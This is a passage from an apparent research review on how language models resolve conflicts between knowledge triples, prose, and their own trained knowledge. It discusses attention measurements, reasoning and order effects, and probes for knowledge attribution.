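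Punctuation mattered much less. Randomly replacing structural characters, such as brackets and separators, with 90 percent probability lowered the triples' share from 31 to 26 percent in GPT-4o-mini and made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, found a clear preference for triples. They made either the triples or the prose false and left the other true. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for five of their 12 models, on questions that either source could answer:

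| Model | No conflict | Triples false | Prose false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 19.2 | 41.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 78.2 | 29.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| o3-mini | 86.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 |

All 12 models did worse when the triples were false. A model that lists both answers also fails, and the prompt warned that the sources might disagree, so the columns don't count how often models followed one format over the other.

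The two studies may differ because they use different kinds of prose. The texts in *Format as a Prior* are about the person or thing the claim concerns, and sometimes include support for the claim, such as references to official records. Zhao and colleagues often use texts about the answer. In one example, the evidence that Richard Nixon died in Los Angeles is a passing remark in a 213-word description of the city. Such a passage competes less strongly with a triple that states the place of death outright. Neither study therefore gives a general ranking of triples and prose.

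The preference also changes when models reason before answering. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false, but lowered it in weaker models such as Qwen3-8B when the prose was false. In the Nixon example, GPT-4o gave both cities when asked directly, but only Los Angeles after reasoning that the text was more detailed and therefore more reliable.

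Order also mattered, but the better order varied by model. When the triples were false, Qwen3-8B scored almost 20 F1 points higher with the correct prose first, whereas several other models did better with it last.

In a related experiment, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, had models forecast whether a risk would be high or low from a series of numbers and a written summary that disagreed. Qwen3 models mostly followed the numbers, while Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B leaned more toward the text. This split between families resembles the one for triples and prose. But Llama and Mistral were also slightly less accurate when given only the numbers, so some of their apparent preference may come from difficulty reading numbers. Nearly all the models did better when the correct source came last.

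### Attention and the winning format

Liu and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Triples, tables and infoboxes got more attention than prose in all nine comparisons, but the models relied more on prose in seven of them. Attention share is therefore a poor predictor of which format a model relies on.

The reported 82.35 percent rate at which models favored the less-attended source almost certainly counts comparisons between formats rather than individual answers. It equals 14 out of 17. Three models and six format pairs make 18 comparisons, and the format with less attention won 14. The figure is therefore weak evidence about individual questions. The prose might still win more often on questions where it gets more attention than usual.

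The same problem affects the claim that unequal attention makes a model less likely to mention both answers. The reported correlations, −0.31, −0.37 and −0.54, can be reproduced exactly from six averages per model, and correlations of that size are unremarkable with six points.

Their intervention is better evidence. While the model wrote its answer, they rescaled the attention weights so that the two sources got equal totals. The share of answers that mentioned both claims rose from about 14 to 19 percent, but the winner stayed the same in all 18 comparisons. When tables competed with prose, the rescaling moved attention to the prose, and prose won two to three percentage points more often in each model. This effect is in the direction one would expect if attention mattered, but it is small.

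The rescaling applied only to the steps that generate the answer. If the sources came before the question, the question's tokens may already have taken in information from the source the model favored. A stronger test would also block attention from those tokens to the sources, and measure the gap between the log-probabilities of the two competing answers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) does something similar with two conflicting sources, one marked as primary. Weakening the primary source narrowed its answer's lead, and weakening the other source sometimes widened it.

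Attention is a better guide to which fact a model uses when the competing facts share a format. *STALE* (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models old conversations containing information that a newer conversation had made out of date. Correct answers tended to go with relatively more attention to the newer conversation, especially in the middle layers. In Liu's experiments with codes hidden in long texts, attention to the correct statement fell from 0.51–0.77 in a short prompt to 0.17–0.31 among competing statements. Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half of that attention with little harm before it failed abruptly.

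Both studies compare one stretch of ordinary text with another, so neither side gets extra attention for its brackets and line breaks. *Format as a Prior* averages over whole formats, so if structured formats draw a fixed amount of extra attention, that could hide a real relation between attention and the answer. A researcher could look for this relation by comparing questions within one pair of formats and checking whether the model's answer follows the triples more often when their attention share is above its average for that pair.

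### Knowledge from training

A model can also answer from what it learned in training, without using either format. In the Shapley example, the 0.20 scored with neither format comes from this knowledge and lucky guesses. If that score were 0.90, only 0.05 would be left to divide between the triples and the prose, even if the model had used both.

A model's learned knowledge still affects its answers when it is told to use the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse on tasks that required the supplied text when that text contradicted what they had learned. How often a model follows the prompt also varies with the questions. In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave the prompt's answer to 75 of 120 questions and its remembered answer to 37. On another dataset, it followed the prompt in 734 of 779 cases.

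*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) adds that the right answer to a conflict depends on the wording of the request, such as whether it says "Based on this document" or "Based on your own knowledge." A format study should keep that wording fixed and also run each question once without any facts. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) includes a no-facts condition and another in which the model may use only the supplied graph facts and must reply that they are insufficient if they don't contain the answer.

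Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to detect the source of a model's answer when its sources don't conflict. For each Wikipedia passage, they asked a model in three ways for a name in it. If the model could supply the name, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in and removed a different one, so the model had to take it from the passage. Each prompt ended with a cue such as "The town is called", and they recorded the model's internal vectors as it continued the sentence.

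They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those vectors whether the name came from memory or from the passage. On new examples from three models, it reached an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token. A classifier given only the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording contained some of the information needed to identify the source, but not most of it. The probe was also right 92 to 99.6 percent of the time on two other question sets.

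When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe labeled 87.1 percent of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly default to the prompt. They may be right, but nobody knows the correct labels for these cases, and the probe was trained only on cases with one usable source.

With unrelated passages in general, the probe labeled 92 percent of answers as recalled. In another test, they put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, where it was not evidence for anything, and the probe's accuracy fell to 72 percent. The probe therefore responds partly to the mere presence of the answer's words, which could account for some of the 87.1 percent.

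### Contradiction compared with agreement

Brink and colleagues object to contradiction tests because they mix the source of an answer with how a model resolves a conflict. The objection is reasonable for tests that compare formats. GPT-4o chose the text about Nixon after comparing it with the triple, which would have been unnecessary if both had named the same city. A model that favors detailed prose when the formats conflict could still take its answer from the triples when they agree.

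The probe's F1 score was only 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts that contradicted the model's knowledge, which suggests that conflict changes something. The topics in that test were also new to the probe, which could explain part of the drop. It still did better than an earlier probe trained on contradictions (0.64 to 0.76), so prompts with and without conflict must have a good deal in common.

The reply to the objection is that when two sources agree, the answer does not show which one the model used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Llama-3.1-8B gave the shared answer to 119 of 120 questions when the passage matched its stored knowledge. That result is possible whether the model always used the passage, always used its stored knowledge, or did something in between. The same problem arises when triples and prose agree, so comparing accuracy across the both-formats prompts of Dai and colleagues could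 give only a first estimate.

A researcher could adapt the probe to formats by training it on prompts that contain both triples and prose but state the needed fact in only one of them. The probe's labels would again be unverifiable for prompts that state the fact in both, but the researcher could check them on contradictory prompts, where the model's answer shows which format the fact came from.

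A small difference in wording might avoid the problem more directly. The triple could name the architect as "Frank Gehry" and the sentence as "Frank O. Gehry", with the two spellings swapped in half of the prompts. Both are correct, so the copies wouldn't contradict each other, and the spelling in the model's reply would hint at which copy it used. Many models would probably write the more common form regardless, and those replies wouldn't indicate which copy was used. But if a model's spelling changed with the swap, that would be evidence of which copy it relies on when the two agree, which removing or contradicting a copy can't provide.
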